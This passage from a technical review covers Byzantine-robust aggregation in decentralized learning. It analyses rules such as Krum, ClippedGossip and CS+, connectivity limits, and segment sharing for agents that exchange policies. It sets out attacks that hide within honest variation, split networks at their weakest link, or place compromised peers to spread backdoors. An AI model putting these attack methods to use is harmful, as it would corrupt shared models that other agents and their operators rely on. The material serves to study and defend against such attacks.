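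The median can also go wrong when every peer is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a digit classifier on 16 machines with data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With the median, accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common digits, because the median discarded what the machines learned from the rest. The trimmed mean did not have this limit. Cars that learn to drive could have the same problem if only one in five has met a rare but dangerous situation, because the parameters it learned there would look like outliers next to the others' parameters.

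### Choosing neighbours by distance

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed for the server setting, picks one of the received vectors and discards the rest. It scores each vector by its squared distances to the vectors closest to it, and the lowest score wins:

score(i) = Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 vectors closest to xᵢ

Here n is the number of vectors and f is the assumed number of compromised senders. In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so the rule scores each value against the two closest to it. The values 1.0 and 1.1 score 0.02, the values 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and 50 scores about 4,770. The rule breaks the tie between 1.0 and 1.1 by choosing the sender with the smaller identifier.

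The score has to leave out distant vectors. Blanchard and colleagues show that if it included every vector, two colluders could get one of their vectors selected. One would send a huge vector that drags the overall mean far away. The other would send that mean, which has the smallest total squared distance to all the vectors.

Krum's original guarantee requires n > 2f + 2 and honest gradients that all come from the same distribution with little noise. For n = 5 and f = 1, the formula allows a typical error of at most 24% of the true gradient's length. Parameters do not fit these conditions well, since honest agents' parameters need not be scattered around a single true value. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound that depends only on the spread of the honest vectors. The bound applies to a slightly modified Krum that uses the n − f nearest vectors, and it holds for any f below n/2. The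 squared distance between the output and the honest mean is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest vectors' average squared distance from that mean. For n = 5 and f = 1, this factor is 8, so the output may lie up to about 2.8 times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest vector.

For agents that share neural networks, one advantage of Krum is that it returns a complete policy sent by a neighbour, whereas a coordinate-wise rule can combine parameters into a policy that no agent has ever run. However, the agent then learns from only one neighbour, which may be the compromised one.

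Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, let each agent measure distance from its own parameters. In nearest-neighbour averaging, an agent waits for n − f − 1 messages, drops the f that lie furthest from its own parameters, and averages the others with its own:

xᵢ ← (xᵢ + sum of the n − 2f − 1 closest received vectors) / (n − 2f)

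An agent does not wait for the last f messages, because compromised peers may never send them. Suppose that n = 5 and f = 1, and that an agent at 1.0 has received 0.9, 1.2 and 50. It drops 50 and moves to 1.03, the average of its own value and the other two. The compromised peer's value is counted only if it is closer to 1.0 than 1.2 is, but it can be below 1.0. If the peer sends 0.81 instead of 50, the agent drops the honest 1.2 and moves to 0.90.

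Farhadkhani and colleagues combine this rule with momentum in a method called MoNNA. They assume that all agents can reach one another, that they start from identical parameters, and that at most one in eleven is compromised. With more gradient computations, the guarantee extends to just under one in five. The identical start matters for neural networks because an honest policy with two hidden units swapped would look like an outlier. The analysis guarantees only that one exchange reduces the honest agents' average squared distance from their mean by at least 1.2%. The method did much better in practice, where image classifiers trained with a fifth of the agents faulty came close to the accuracy of ordinary training under each of four attacks.

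### Clipping around one's own parameters

Clipping keeps every message but shortens the long ones. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, have each agent compute the difference between every neighbour's parameters and its own. The agent shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, then adds up the results with the usual gossip weights:

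xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ), where clip(z, τ) = z × min(1, τ/‖z‖)

The agent is again at 1.0, with a weight of 0.2 for each of the five values and τ = 0.2. The honest neighbours' differences of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 count in full, while the compromised peer's difference of 49 is reduced to 0.2, so the agent moves to 1.08. If the peer sends −50 instead, the agent stays at 1.0. A compromised neighbour can move the receiver by at most its weight times τ, here 0.04, whatever value it sends.

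Everything then depends on the radius. The theorem of He and colleagues uses

τᵢ² = (1/δᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over honest neighbours j

where δᵢ is the total weight of i's compromised neighbours and E denotes the expected value. An agent could compute this only if it knew which neighbours were honest, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, object. For practical use, He and colleagues suggest setting the radius from the distances of the closest neighbours. This worked well in their experiments, but the theorem does not cover it.

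Keeping the radius fixed does not solve the problem either. In *Robust Distributed Estimation*, van Elst, Colin and Clémençon (2025) consider agents that meet in random pairs to estimate an average, some of them with corrupted values. With a fixed radius, ClippedGossip eventually reaches the ordinary mean, outliers included. The two agents in a pair move towards each other by the same clipped amount, so the total over all agents never changes and clipping only delays the result. Their method, GoTrim, estimates the trimmed mean of the whole network. Agents pass their original values around at random, and each estimates the rank of its own value by comparing it with the values it receives. Only values of middle rank count towards the estimate. GoTrim handles corrupted data, but it relies on the agents that hold such data to follow the procedure.

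With the 2025 CS+ rule, an agent can compute the clipping radius. If all neighbours have equal weight and at most b are compromised, the radius is the length of the 2b-th longest difference. At least b of the 2b longest differences come from honest neighbours, so an attacker cannot push the radius above the longest honest difference. In the example, b = 1 and the lengths are 49, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the radius is the second longest, 0.2. The agent again moves to 1.08 if it takes a fifth of each clipped difference. When weights differ, b stands for the total weight of the compromised neighbours.

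Gaucher and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of CS+ that is half their bound for nearest-neighbour trimming. They also tested both methods on digit classifiers in a sparse network, using an attack that finds where the network is most weakly connected and pushes the two sides apart. CS+ withstood the attack, but it did more damage to nearest-neighbour trimming and ClippedGossip than older attacks did.

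Most of these rules depend on someone's guess of how many peers are compromised:

| Rule | What the agent must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | More than half of the values are honest |
| Trimmed mean | A limit b on the bad values, and more than 2b values in all |
| Krum (original) | A limit f on the compromised senders, and more than 2f + 2 vectors |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | A limit f, with everyone in contact with everyone |
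| ClippedGossip | A clipping radius, which in theory requires knowing who is honest |
| CS+ | A limit b on the number or weight of compromised neighbours |

The agents cannot check this guess while they train. If it is too low, the guarantee lapses without any warning.

### Attacks within the honest spread

In the first example, the compromised peer could shift the trimmed mean by only 0.05 from the honest mean. But a policy has many coordinates, and a shift of 0.05 on each of a million coordinates moves the policy a distance of √(1,000,000 × 0.05²) = 50. An honest neighbour may be just as far away, but honest deviations point in different directions and partly cancel when an agent averages several neighbours, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of every shift.

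*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares this weakness with the best error any rule could achieve. Let ε be the compromised share, d the number of coordinates and σ a limit on the spread of the honest vectors in any single direction. If nothing else is known about the honest vectors, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can reach the order of σ√(εd), while the best possible error is of order σ√ε. The gap is a factor of √d, which is 1,000 for a million parameters.

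Rules that compare whole vectors by distance have a different weakness, which *Cronus* (2019) describes for Krum. Suppose every honest vector differs from the honest mean by 0.05 on each of a million coordinates, in random directions. Each then lies 50 away from the mean. A compromised peer can send the mean with one coordinate changed by 50, and this vector is about as close to the honest ones as they are to one another. If the changed coordinate is the offset for one action in the network's last layer, the policy will take that action almost every time. The Bulyan rule addresses this by selecting vectors with Krum and then trimming them coordinate by coordinate.

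*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack on training that hides within the normal variation among honest workers' gradients. Colluding workers estimate that variation, then all shift their gradients by the same small amount. Some honest gradients lie further from the average than the shifted ones, so robust rules tend to discard honest workers and keep the colluders. With fewer than a quarter of the workers colluding, the accuracy of models trained on three image datasets fell by 50%. The colluders also planted backdoors, and on two of the datasets this did not reduce accuracy.

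Such a small shift does so much damage because it repeats. If honest noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per round and the attackers also shift the result by 0.05 per round, then after 100 rounds the noise adds up to about 0.5, because independent errors partly cancel, while the shift adds up to 5. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can prevent this buildup if it ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all ignore this history, so however long training continues, they keep an error proportional to the compromised share and to the variance of the noise.

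Their remedy is momentum, a running average of each worker's gradients g:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces independent noise to 23% of its original standard deviation but leaves a constant shift at full size, so attackers have to cut their shift to about a quarter to stay hidden. Agents that gossip use the running average for their own learning step before they exchange parameters, as in MoNNA and ClippedGossip. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues with 25 workers on small colour images, momentum generally improved every rule, especially against attacks that hide in the honest spread. Centred clipping, which clips each worker's message around the previous round's result, performed best.

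*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that circumvents centred clipping by exploiting the centre, which the server broadcasts to everyone. Defences that use momentum also rely on the same workers staying compromised. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulates three workers, only one of which is compromised at a time, and changes the compromised worker between 45 and 999 times over 3,000 rounds. Despite the honest majority in every round, the median of the workers' running averages led training to the wrong solution, because a worker that has just become honest again still carries its earlier false gradients in its average. Malware that moves from one vehicle to the next could have the same effect.

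### Why newer rules filter differences

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum estimate the centre of the parameters one agent receives. In a sparse network of differing agents, that centre may be far from the centre of all the agents' parameters.

Even without an attacker or a robust rule, agents on the line A–B–C can settle on a value other than their mean. Suppose A, B and C hold 0, 7 and 0, which have a mean of 2.33. Repeated equal averaging gives B a weight of 3/7, as before, so all three settle at 3. Using a median adds another bias, since B receives two zeros and its value drops from 7 to 0 in the first step.

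Now let each agent move by a third of the difference along each of its links. A and C rise from 0 to 7/3, and B falls from 7 to 7 − 14/3 = 7/3. All three reach the true mean in one step. This works because the two ends of a link move by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves the total unchanged. Gaucher and colleagues therefore apply the robust rule to differences from the agent's own parameters:

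xᵢ ← xᵢ − η F(xᵢ − xⱼ for all neighbours j)

where F is the rule and η the step size. Clipping can upset the balance if the two ends of a link use different radii, or if one end lies. But if the network is connected well enough, the squared shift of the honest mean in one exchange of CS+ is at most 4bη times the honest agents' average squared distance from that mean. Compromised neighbours therefore have little power over honest agents that already agree.

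He et al. measured how badly the older rules can perform when agents differ. They connected two tightly knit groups by a single link, with no attackers, and gave one group the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean, the first group's models stayed at about 50% accuracy because the agent at the end of the link received only one message from the other group and discarded it as an outlier. ClippedGossip did as well as ordinary gossip, but two other rules did no better than the trimmed mean. These were the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, and a filter that tests received models on the agent's own data. The filter failed because the other group's models do poorly on digits they weren't trained on, and selective mixing could reject useful policies for the same reason.

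Adding a second link between the groups did not help the older rules. They exceeded 50% accuracy only when He and colleagues also had each agent average random batches of the models it received before applying the rule. Even when all agents had similar data, the trimmed mean could leave the groups with incompatible models. On colour images, averaging the models within each group produced a model with more than 80% accuracy, but averaging across both groups produced one with less than 30%.

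CS+ would not help either when a single link joins two groups of agents. With b = 1, the agent at the end of that link sees one large difference and several small ones. The second-largest difference sets the clipping radius, so the agent clips the message from the other group almost to nothing. This clipping is justified because an agent that must allow for one compromised neighbour cannot rely on a single link.

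### When a plain weighted mean does better

Peng, Li and colleagues reported in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (January 2026) that a plain weighted mean can match or beat robust rules against label poisoning, a weak but realistic kind of attack. In this attack, some agents train on false labels but otherwise follow the protocol. In the digit tests, the poisoned agent relabelled every digit k as 9 − k.

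The weights have to satisfy a condition that the line A–B–C with equal averaging does not. For every agent, both the weights it gives and the weights others give it must sum to one. No agent then has more influence on the final average than any other, so one poisoned agent among ten counts for a tenth wherever it sits. A robust rule, by contrast, works on one neighbourhood at a time, and its error depends on the neighbourhood with the largest poisoned share. When the agents' data differ strongly, the remaining errors are of the order of

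weighted mean: δ²ξ²; best robust rule: δ_max²ξ²

where δ is the poisoned share of the whole network, δ_max the largest poisoned share in any honest agent's neighbourhood, and ξ the largest difference between an honest agent's gradient and the honest average. The second expression applies to rules that return the honest value whenever an honest majority agrees on it exactly, as the trimmed mean does.

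One of the test networks has a poisoned agent at the hub and nine honest agents in a line around it. Here δ is 1/10, but the agents at the ends of the line have only one honest neighbour each, so δ_max is 1/3. The robust rule's error is then about 11 times as large, ignoring constants that the theory does not specify.

Peng and colleagues find an advantage for the weighted mean if the honest agents' data differ strongly and at least one of these conditions also holds:

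- The poisoned share of the whole network is smaller than the largest share in any honest neighbourhood.
- The honest agents are no longer connected once the poisoned ones are removed.
- The honest agents have few links among themselves and a large share of poisoned neighbours.

The experiments covered all three cases with ten agents, one of them poisoned, on digits and on a harder image set with 100 classes. When each agent had its own classes, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule or among the most accurate. When the agents' data were alike, robust rules did about as well as the weighted mean or better, and they beat it on the network whose hub was poisoned. When the data differed moderately, two robust rules were the most accurate on one of the networks.

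The result depends on limits to the harm a poisoned agent can do. False labels change its gradient by a bounded amount, whereas a peer that can send anything can control the weighted mean completely. A poisoned agent must also keep using the parameters it receives from other agents, unlike the agent that took control of the network in Figura and colleagues' work.

In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent of a poisoned agent is one that learns from a faulty reward but averages faithfully with its neighbours. Robust rules might therefore do more harm than good in a team whose members face very different conditions and whose main risk is a badly set reward. But Peng and colleagues tested only classifiers and measured overall accuracy, which might not reveal a backdoor like the one Gabrielli and Tolomei used false labels to spread through plain averaging.

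## Working out how many compromised peers a network can bear

CS+, the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour averaging all need a limit on the number of compromised peers around an agent. Even with a correct limit, the network may not withstand those peers if the honest agents are too poorly connected to one another. Gaucher and colleagues combined the limit and the connectivity of the honest agents into a test that an operator can apply before training starts.

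### Weight and position

A compromised peer can send a different message along every link, so its influence depends on how many links it has and how much weight they carry. He and colleagues therefore call the compromised share of the whole network irrelevant. The useful quantity is b, the largest total weight that any honest agent gives to compromised neighbours. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of compromised neighbours that any honest agent has.

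In a network with nine honest agents, b = 1 if one compromised peer links to all nine, and also if nine compromised peers each link to a different honest agent. If three compromised peers all link to the same honest agent, b = 3, even though the other eight receive nothing directly from them.

The position of the compromised peers also determines which honest peers can still communicate without them. On the line A–B–C, A and B can still communicate if C is compromised. If B is compromised, A and C can learn about each other only through B, and no aggregation rule can fix that.

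### Measuring how well honest agents connect

Algebraic connectivity measures how firmly a network holds together at its weakest division. To define it, leave out the compromised peers and give each honest agent i a number xᵢ, so that the numbers sum to zero and are not all zero. The connectivity μ₂ is the smallest value that this ratio can take:

Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ xᵢ²

The upper sum runs over the links and the lower one over the agents. If μ₂ is small, the agents can differ a lot overall while direct neighbours hardly differ, so gossip has little to correct. μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, the matrix with each agent's total link weight on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ everywhere else. μ₂ is zero exactly when the network splits into separate pieces.

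For three honest agents on the line A–B–C, the numbers 1, 0, −1 give (1 + 1)/(1 + 0 + 1) = 1, and no other choice gives less, so μ₂ = 1. The numbers −1, 2, −1 give (9 + 9)/6 = 3, which is the largest value, μ_max. One gossip step of size η multiplies either pattern by 1 − η times its ratio. With η = 1/3, the second pattern vanishes in one step, which is why the values 0, 7 and 0 reached their mean so quickly in the earlier example. The first pattern shrinks by only a third per step, so an attacker has more time to sustain it.

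### Where the guarantees end

Gaucher and colleagues require that an exchange bring the honest agents closer, on average, to their original mean. They prove that CS+, which clips the longest differences, achieves this whenever 4b < μ₂, and that no method can have a guarantee based on b and μ₂ alone once 2b reaches μ₂. A version of clipping that uses knowledge of which agents are honest works whenever 2b < μ₂, but whether a practical rule can do the same is an open question.

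The impossibility proof uses three groups of m agents. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to k agents in each other group. One whole group is compromised, and the honest agents don't know which.

Suppose that group 1 holds the value 0, group 2 reports 0 and group 3 reports 1. If group 3 is lying, the honest agents already agree, and a method that guarantees improvement must leave group 1 at 0. But group 1 would receive the same messages if group 2 were the liar, so it must stay at 0 in that case too. An honest group therefore never changes its value if at least one of the other two groups reports the same one.

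Now let groups 1 and 2 be honest, with values 0 and 1. Group 3 reports 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. Neither honest group can change its value, so both remain equally far from their mean of 0.5.

In this network b equals k and the connectivity of the honest agents is 2k, so 2b = μ₂ whatever the group size m. With m = 100 and k = 1, every honest agent has 100 honest neighbours and one compromised neighbour, yet no method can guarantee progress. The large honest majority doesn't help because 99 of those neighbours belong to the agent's own group and face the same two conflicting reports.

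He and colleagues had earlier used a similar argument for two groups joined by one link. A compromised peer with one link into each group can pretend that another whole group is connected through it. Some of the resulting error is unavoidable, however large the real groups are.

### Complete networks and rings

In a complete network, every agent has a link to every other. Suppose that f of n agents are compromised and all links have weight 1. For numbers that sum to zero, the squared differences over all pairs of honest agents add up to n − f times the sum of squares. Hence μ₂ = n − f, while b = f. The two conditions become

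- 2f < n − f, or f < n/3, for any method
- 4f < n − f, or f < n/5, for CS+

Ten agents could therefore tolerate at most three compromised peers in principle, and one with CS+. The limit of one third is much older than CS+. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) proved that the limit also applies when an attacker can delay messages, and gave a method that reaches it. That method made training more than ten times slower than unprotected training. A lighter method, which tolerates just under a sixth of peers being compromised, slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when the agents' data were alike.

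Delays also weaken the guarantee for CS+. If each agent proceeds without waiting for the last messages, whose total weight can be up to b, Gaucher and colleagues' proof requires 8b < μ₂. In a complete network, this lowers the tolerable share of compromised peers from a fifth to a ninth.

Sparse networks do far worse. The table shows nine honest agents in a circle, each linked to its nearest neighbours on both sides. All weights are 1, and every honest agent also has one compromised neighbour, so b = 1. The connectivities follow from the definition.

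| Honest neighbours per agent | μ₂ | Position relative to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.47 | Beyond both limits |
| 4 | 2.12 | No guarantee for CS+, but not beyond the limit for all methods |
| 6 | 5.12 | CS+ guaranteed |
| 8 (complete) | 9 | CS+ guaranteed |

A ring of n agents has connectivity 2 − 2cos(360°/n), which falls to 0.016 for 50 agents, although each agent still has two neighbours. The highest value is 3, for a ring of three agents, so no ring with equal weights can satisfy the CS+ condition if even one honest agent has a compromised neighbour.

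An operator cannot compute μ₂ for the honest agents without knowing which agents are honest, but the connectivity of the whole network gives a lower bound. If the honest agents keep the numbers that produce μ₂ and every compromised peer is assigned zero, the numbers still sum to zero and the extra links add at most b to the ratio. The connectivity of the whole network is therefore at most μ₂ + b. If that connectivity exceeds 5b, CS+ is guaranteed for any placement of compromised peers that gives no honest agent more than b compromised neighbours.

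Changing the weights changes b and μ₂ together. One common choice gives each link the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts. A compromised peer may lie about its count, but it cannot raise its weight above 1/(1 + h), where h is the honest agent's own count. With these weights, agents can also use a step size of 1/2 without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

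### Networks outside the test

A network that misses the guarantee may still resist compromised peers. The theorem shows that there is some network with the same b and μ₂ on which every method fails, but the operator's network may be better. Suppose, for example, that all honest agents on the ring of nine already agree. With b = 1, the CS+ clipping radius is the second-longest of an agent's three differences. That length is zero, so the compromised neighbour can't move anyone.

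Other measures may cover networks that fail this test. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses r-robustness, a measure from 2013. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. If every agent in an r-robust network ignores up to k of its incoming links, the network remains at least (r − k)-robust. A trimmed mean with b = 1 discards two values per parameter, so a 3-robust network stays at least 1-robust for each parameter. The ring of nine also does badly by this measure, because when it is split into arcs of four and five, no agent has more than one neighbour in the other arc. The relationship between r-robustness and algebraic connectivity is still unclear, and Gaucher and colleagues suggest studying it.

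### Agreeing on the wrong value

A guarantee for one exchange does not carry over to a long series of them. Each exchange brings the honest agents closer together, but it also lets compromised peers shift the honest mean a little. The next exchange starts from the shifted mean, so these shifts can add up while the agents appear to be reaching agreement.

For CS+ with step size 1/μ_max, let δ = 4b/μ₂ and γ = μ₂/μ_max. Gaucher and colleagues' bounds for one exchange are

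new spread ≤ √(1 − γ(1 − δ)) × old spread

shift of the mean ≤ √(γδ) × old spread

where the spread is the root-mean-square distance of the honest agents from their own mean. For nine fully connected honest agents with b = 1, γ is 1 and δ is 4/9, so both factors equal 2/3. If the spread starts at 1, it is at most (2/3)ᵗ after t exchanges, and the total shift is at most

2/3 + (2/3)² + … + (2/3)ᵗ = 2(1 − (2/3)ᵗ)

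After five exchanges the spread is at most 0.13, but the mean may have moved by as much as 1.74. In the long run, the agents could agree almost perfectly on a value twice as far from the original mean as they typically were at the start. This is an upper bound, and a real attack may achieve much less. Still, close agreement among the agents doesn't show that they haven't been misled.

Adding honest agents reduces the possible drift. In a complete network, the bound on the total drift is √δ/(1 − √δ) times the initial spread. This equals the initial spread when there are 16 honest agents for each compromised one, and a quarter of it when there are 99. An operator who cares about where the agents end up should therefore aim well above the minimum of just over four honest agents for each compromised one.

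During training, agents learn locally between exchanges, which creates new differences among them that compromised peers can exploit. In the theory for ordinary gradient training, exchanging more often reduces the error that remains however long training runs. With one exchange per learning step, this error is of order ζ²/(γ²(1 − δ)²), where ζ measures how much the honest agents' gradients differ. Repeating the exchange until the agents nearly agree multiplies it by about γδ. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the remaining error is about twenty times smaller, but each step needs roughly twenty exchanges, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reinforcement learning does not satisfy all the assumptions behind these formulas, since changing the policy also changes the data.

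### Attacks on the weakest connection

An attacker who knows the network can try to keep parts of it from agreeing. The Dissensus attack of He and colleagues does this one agent at a time by opposing the pull of the agent's honest neighbours. Suppose an agent is at 0, its two honest neighbours are at 1 and 2, and all links have weight 1. The honest neighbours pull it upwards by 1 + 2 = 3. Under plain gossip, a compromised neighbour that sends −3 cancels this pull, and a lower value drives the agent away from its honest neighbours.

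He et al. tested the Dissensus attack against ClippedGossip on two tightly knit groups of image classifiers joined by a single link. When compromised peers near the link had enough weight, the average of all honest models performed worse than the average of the honest models in either group. The groups had apparently settled on different solutions. In a fleet of cars, this could produce two sets of policies that work separately but fail when mixed.

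Gaucher and colleagues designed the Spectral Heterogeneity attack for a long series of exchanges, whereas Dissensus is planned only one exchange ahead. The attack uses the Fiedler vector, the set of numbers xᵢ that gives the smallest ratio in the definition of μ₂. The signs of these numbers divide the network at its weakest connection. The attackers measure how far the honest agents already disagree along this division, then push the two sides further apart. On an honest line A–B–C with values 2, 4 and 6, they push A down and C up and leave B alone. Gossip corrects this kind of disagreement most slowly, so the effects of successive pushes last.

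The size of the push matters as much as its direction. If it is too large, a trimming rule removes it and the defence looks perfect. Gaucher and colleagues therefore searched separately for the size that would distort each honest agent's result the most.

The main tests used two groups of 13 honest agents. Each agent had links to everyone in its own group and to eight agents in the other, which gives μ₂ = 16. For this network, the theoretical guarantee for CS+ holds with up to three compromised neighbours per agent, while the one for trimming by distance holds with only one. No method can have a guarantee with eight or more. The agents trained digit classifiers for 300 rounds, each with one to eleven compromised neighbours. In a simpler task, they averaged vectors of five numbers, with the two groups starting from values that were far apart.

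In the digit tests, CS+ held up better than trimming and ClippedGossip. Those tests also included an older rule, iterative outlier scissors, which Spectral Heterogeneity damaged more than Dissensus or the attack from *A Little Is Enough* did. Across the experiments, the methods broke down in the order that the theory predicts, and trimming failed before the limit that applies to all methods. The averaging results come from six runs per setting, but the image results come from only one, so small differences between rules in the image tests mean little. On colour images, the two splitting attacks sometimes affected the training loss without a matching change in test accuracy, so someone who monitors only accuracy could miss them.

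These results also suggest strengthening a network by adding links between its groups. If the honest agents are divided into any two equal halves, assigning 1 to one half and −1 to the other in the definition of μ₂ shows that μ₂ is at most twice the average number of links each agent has to the other half. The CS+ guarantee therefore requires this average to exceed 2b for every such division. Extra links within a tight group do not help meet this requirement, whereas He and colleagues nearly doubled a related measure of connectivity, from 0.0154 to 0.0286, by adding one link between their groups.

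### Where compromised peers do most harm

An attacker who can compromise only a few agents will choose them carefully. Gabrielli and Tolomei compared ways of choosing five agents out of 50, using the exposure score, which adds up the shares of attackers' messages that reach honest agents. Their search adds agents one at a time, each time picking the one that raises the score most, and then swaps agents until no single swap raises it further. The search needs only the table of weights, so it can be done without training runs.

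The experiments used six kinds of network, with an average of about four to five links per agent, and plain averaging as the aggregation rule. The table gives the share of triggered images on which honest classifiers showed the backdoor after 30 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Random positions | Agents with most links | Exposure search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
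| Tight groups with more links between them | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| A few large hubs | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Loose communities | 27.2% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| Dense core with a sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Links between nearby agents | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

Where some agents are much better connected than others, the positions of the compromised agents can more than triple the damage. In the regular networks, position makes little difference. Protecting the agents with the most links is a reasonable precaution in a network with hubs, but it would miss the dangerous positions in a network where agents connect by distance, as vehicles with short-range radios do. In that network, compromising the five agents with the most links did slightly less harm than compromising five random ones, perhaps because the most-linked agents lie close together and share many neighbours.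 The exposure score accounts for this overlap.

A defence can look stronger than it is when tested against poorly placed attackers, as Gabrielli and Tolomei showed for BALANCE. They did not test CS+. Gaucher and colleagues' own experiments on random networks spread the attackers evenly, giving every honest agent the same number of compromised neighbours. Operators can run the exposure search on their own network, restrict it to placements within their limit b, and test the defence with attackers in the positions it finds.

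Another option is to do without a fixed network. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each agent requests models from a new random set of peers in every round and combines them with a robust rule. Compromised peers cannot send models to agents that have not asked for them. With 1,000 agents, 100 of them compromised, and 30 random requests per agent per round, there is a less than 0.4% chance that any honest agent receives more compromised than honest models, counting its own, in any of 1,000 rounds. On image tasks with up to a fifth of the agents compromised, El Mrini and colleagues found their method more robust than fixed networks with the same amount of communication. But the method requires every agent to be able to reach every other, and cars that communicate only within a few hundred metres cannot do this.

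## Choosing segments and the number of copies to collect

An agent that exchanges segments must decide how to divide the policy and how many copies of each segment to collect. Dividing the policy gives little protection by itself, because it spreads a compromised peer's parameters over more reference policies in smaller amounts without changing their average share. The agent gains real protection by collecting several copies of the same segment from different neighbours and comparing them.

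### Smaller doses, more often

Suppose an agent has eight neighbours, one of them compromised, and builds each reference policy from four segments, each from a different neighbour. A reference policy then contains a segment from the compromised peer with probability 4/8 = 0.5. If the agent builds three reference policies independently, at least one contains a bad segment with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If the agent instead takes each reference policy whole from a single neighbour, each one is bad with probability 1/8 = 0.125, and at least one of three is bad with probability 1 − (7/8)³ ≈ 0.33.

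The average share of bad parameters is one eighth in both cases. With segments, half the reference policies have bad values in a quarter of their parameters, and without segments, an eighth of the policies are entirely bad. The table gives the same calculation for other neighbourhoods.

| Compromised neighbours | One reference policy, whole | One reference policy, four segments | At least one of three, whole | At least one of three, four segments | Average bad share |
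|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 33% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 79% | 58% | 99% | 25% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 25% |

An agent with only four neighbours needs all of them for four segments, so a single compromised neighbour affects every reference policy. Yu and colleagues use fewer segments when an agent has fewer than four neighbours, so with two or three neighbours every reference policy still contains something from each of them.

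The harm from this depends on what the peer sends. If it sends garbage that always fails the advantage test, an agent with eight neighbours discards half its reference policies instead of an eighth, and loses three sevenths of the honest parameters it collected. A mildly harmful segment may instead pass the test because it is combined with segments from honest peers, whereas a whole policy from the same peer would be tested alone.

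If each segment of a reference policy comes from a different neighbour, a compromised peer can change only one segment of that policy. A backdoor that needs matching changes in the first and last segments therefore can't arrive in a single reference policy, but it can arrive across several, because the agent takes a step towards every reference policy it accepts. With three reference policies per round, the chance that the compromised peer has supplied a particular segment at least once is 33% after one round and 98% after ten. Segments from honest peers may undo some of the change in the meantime. The compromised peer also knows which segment to tamper with, because each request in the protocol of Yu and colleagues includes the identity of the requesting agent and the segment it wants.

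There is some evidence that sharing less of a model helps. *Resilience in Online Federated Learning* (Lari, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) studied clients that send a central server only a fraction of their updates, originally to save bandwidth. When some clients added noise to what they sent, the method still converged and withstood the noise better than other leading algorithms. But the paper analysed linear regression, and noise has no chosen direction. Its clients also send less in total, whereas an agent that assembles a reference policy still takes in a full policy's worth of other agents' parameters.

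### What cutting does to a robust rule

If every neighbour sends every segment, segmentation does not change the result of the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because both treat each parameter separately.

Krum and clipping use the lengths of whole vectors, so cutting a policy into segments changes their results. If a policy has two parameters and a neighbour's values differ from the agent's by 3 and 4, the distance between them is 5. Clipping the whole difference to a radius of 1 leaves 0.6 and 0.8. Clipping each parameter separately to the same radius leaves 1 and 1, which points in a different direction and has length 1.41. In general, clipping S segments to the same radius raises the limit on the total change by a factor of √S. To keep the old limit, an operator has to divide the radius by √S, which halves it for four segments.

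If Krum chooses separately for each segment, it may pick different senders, and the agent may end up with a combined policy that no agent has run. Separate choices also give a careful attacker more chances to be picked. Suppose the attacker's parameters look as ordinary as everyone else's, so that Krum picks them one time in nine. If Krum makes four independent choices, at least one segment comes from the attacker about 38% of the time.

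In return, cutting by layer makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate its whole deviation in a few important parameters. *Cronus* describes this weakness in Krum. The traffic that Yu and colleagues report implies a policy of about 68,100 parameters, which fits a network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and two outputs. The table uses an invented difference of 0.05 in every parameter to show how far a typical honest policy lies from the honest mean.

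| Part of the policy | Parameters | Typical honest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | 68,098 | 13.0 |
| One of four equal segments | about 17,025 | 6.5 |
| First layer | 1,792 | 2.1 |
| Middle layer | 65,792 | 12.8 |
| Final layer | 514 | 1.1 |

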